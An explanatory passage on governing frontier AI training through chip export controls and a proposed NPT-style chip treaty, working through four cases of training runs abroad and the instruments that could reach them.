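Belfield's proposed treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, is modelled on Article III of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which places restrictions on nuclear exports to states that do not accept international safeguards. Countries that make advanced chips would agree not to sell large quantities to any state without a certified system for regulating frontier training. An international agency would set the standards and check compliance.

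This would largely remove the need for extraterritorial authority. If Malaysia wanted chips, it would have to pass its own law on training, and Malaysian officials would enforce it. Unlike an American licence condition, the law would also apply to chips from elsewhere.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that an international council, possibly under the G7, OECD or United Nations, set the export rules and that national agencies issue the licences. O'Keefe would also require the countries that gain most from AI to share the benefits, for example through subsidised access to models, so that other countries have a reason to accept the restrictions.

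Belfield acknowledges that such a treaty could divide the world into countries that may own large clusters and countries that may not, a common complaint about the nuclear treaty. He expects the Emirates and Saudi Arabia in particular might resent the limits. Existing chip controls also give reason for caution, since the American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* lists uneven enforcement among allies as one of their weaknesses. Inspections could also take years to arrange, since the International Atomic Energy Agency agreed its model for comprehensive inspections more than a decade after its founding.

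### Four training runs abroad

The following cases show how far the current chip controls reach and which other instruments could do more.

| Case | Do current chip controls reach it? | Most suitable instrument |
|---|---|---|
| An American laboratory trains through a Gulf subsidiary | only through conditions on the host's chips, if any | law on American parent companies |
| A Chinese laboratory rents chips in Malaysia | yes, above the rental threshold | chip licence |
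| A developer moves its headquarters to an allied country | no | market rules, or an agreement with the ally |
| A state trains on Huawei chips at home | not the training itself | treaty with verification |

Suppose an American laboratory sets up an Emirati subsidiary and rents 50,000 GB300s from G42 for a frontier run. The rule on remote access does not apply, because the customer is American. G42 can buy chips without a licence until 2027, so BIS cannot attach new conditions to those purchases, although the unpublished terms of the 2025 approval might restrict training. BIS would have more influence in Saudi Arabia, because Humain still needs licences and BIS could make one conditional on safety reviews for large tenants. But the laboratory could then choose Abu Dhabi. A law that made the American parent responsible would cover both countries, regardless of who owned the chips.

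Control of chips works best as a substitute for legal authority when a Chinese laboratory trains a model in Malaysia. The United States has no authority over the laboratory as a company, and the training takes place outside US territory. Yet the data centre operator needs an American licence for any rental above 12 million TPP. BIS could refuse the licence, or grant it on condition that the operator monitors the training run. The laboratory could still rent smaller amounts from several unrelated operators, or rent from a data centre in the United States, where the rule does not apply. A Malaysian law could cover all training in Malaysia, but Malaysia has little reason to pass one that drives away customers unless its neighbours pass similar laws.

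If a San Francisco AI developer moved its headquarters and training to London, it could import as many chips as it could afford. The diffusion rule's exception for close allies would have allowed this too. BIS could cut off the developer's supply, for example by adding it to the Entity List. But that would punish a British company for training lawfully in Britain, and other allies would wonder whether BIS might do the same to their companies.

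Congress could make it harder for developers to avoid a training law by moving abroad. Under American tax law, a company that moves its legal home abroad still counts as American if its former shareholders own at least 80 per cent of the new parent. A training law could adopt the same test. It could also follow the EU and set conditions for any model sold in the United States, which few frontier developers could ignore. An agreement with Britain on common standards would be the easiest way to regulate the training itself, since British regulators would enforce the standards in Britain.

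Suppose a Chinese government laboratory trains a model for its own use on Huawei's Ascend processors in Inner Mongolia. BIS's 2025 guidance treats the use of some of these chips as a likely violation of American law, but BIS cannot enforce that inside China. The laboratory sells nothing in Europe and rents no computing power from cloud companies. American controls on memory and chipmaking equipment limit how many processors Huawei can make, and so how large the training run can be, but they do not affect how the laboratory tests the model.

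Only an agreement that China accepts could do that. O'Keefe thinks his plan would work best if private companies do most frontier development, because governments may be less willing to regulate their own projects. Verification would also be difficult. Belfield notes that during the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union monitored early arms agreements with satellites and other means that did not need the other side's cooperation. Satellites can also find a large data centre and help analysts estimate its power supply, but they cannot show what its chips are training.
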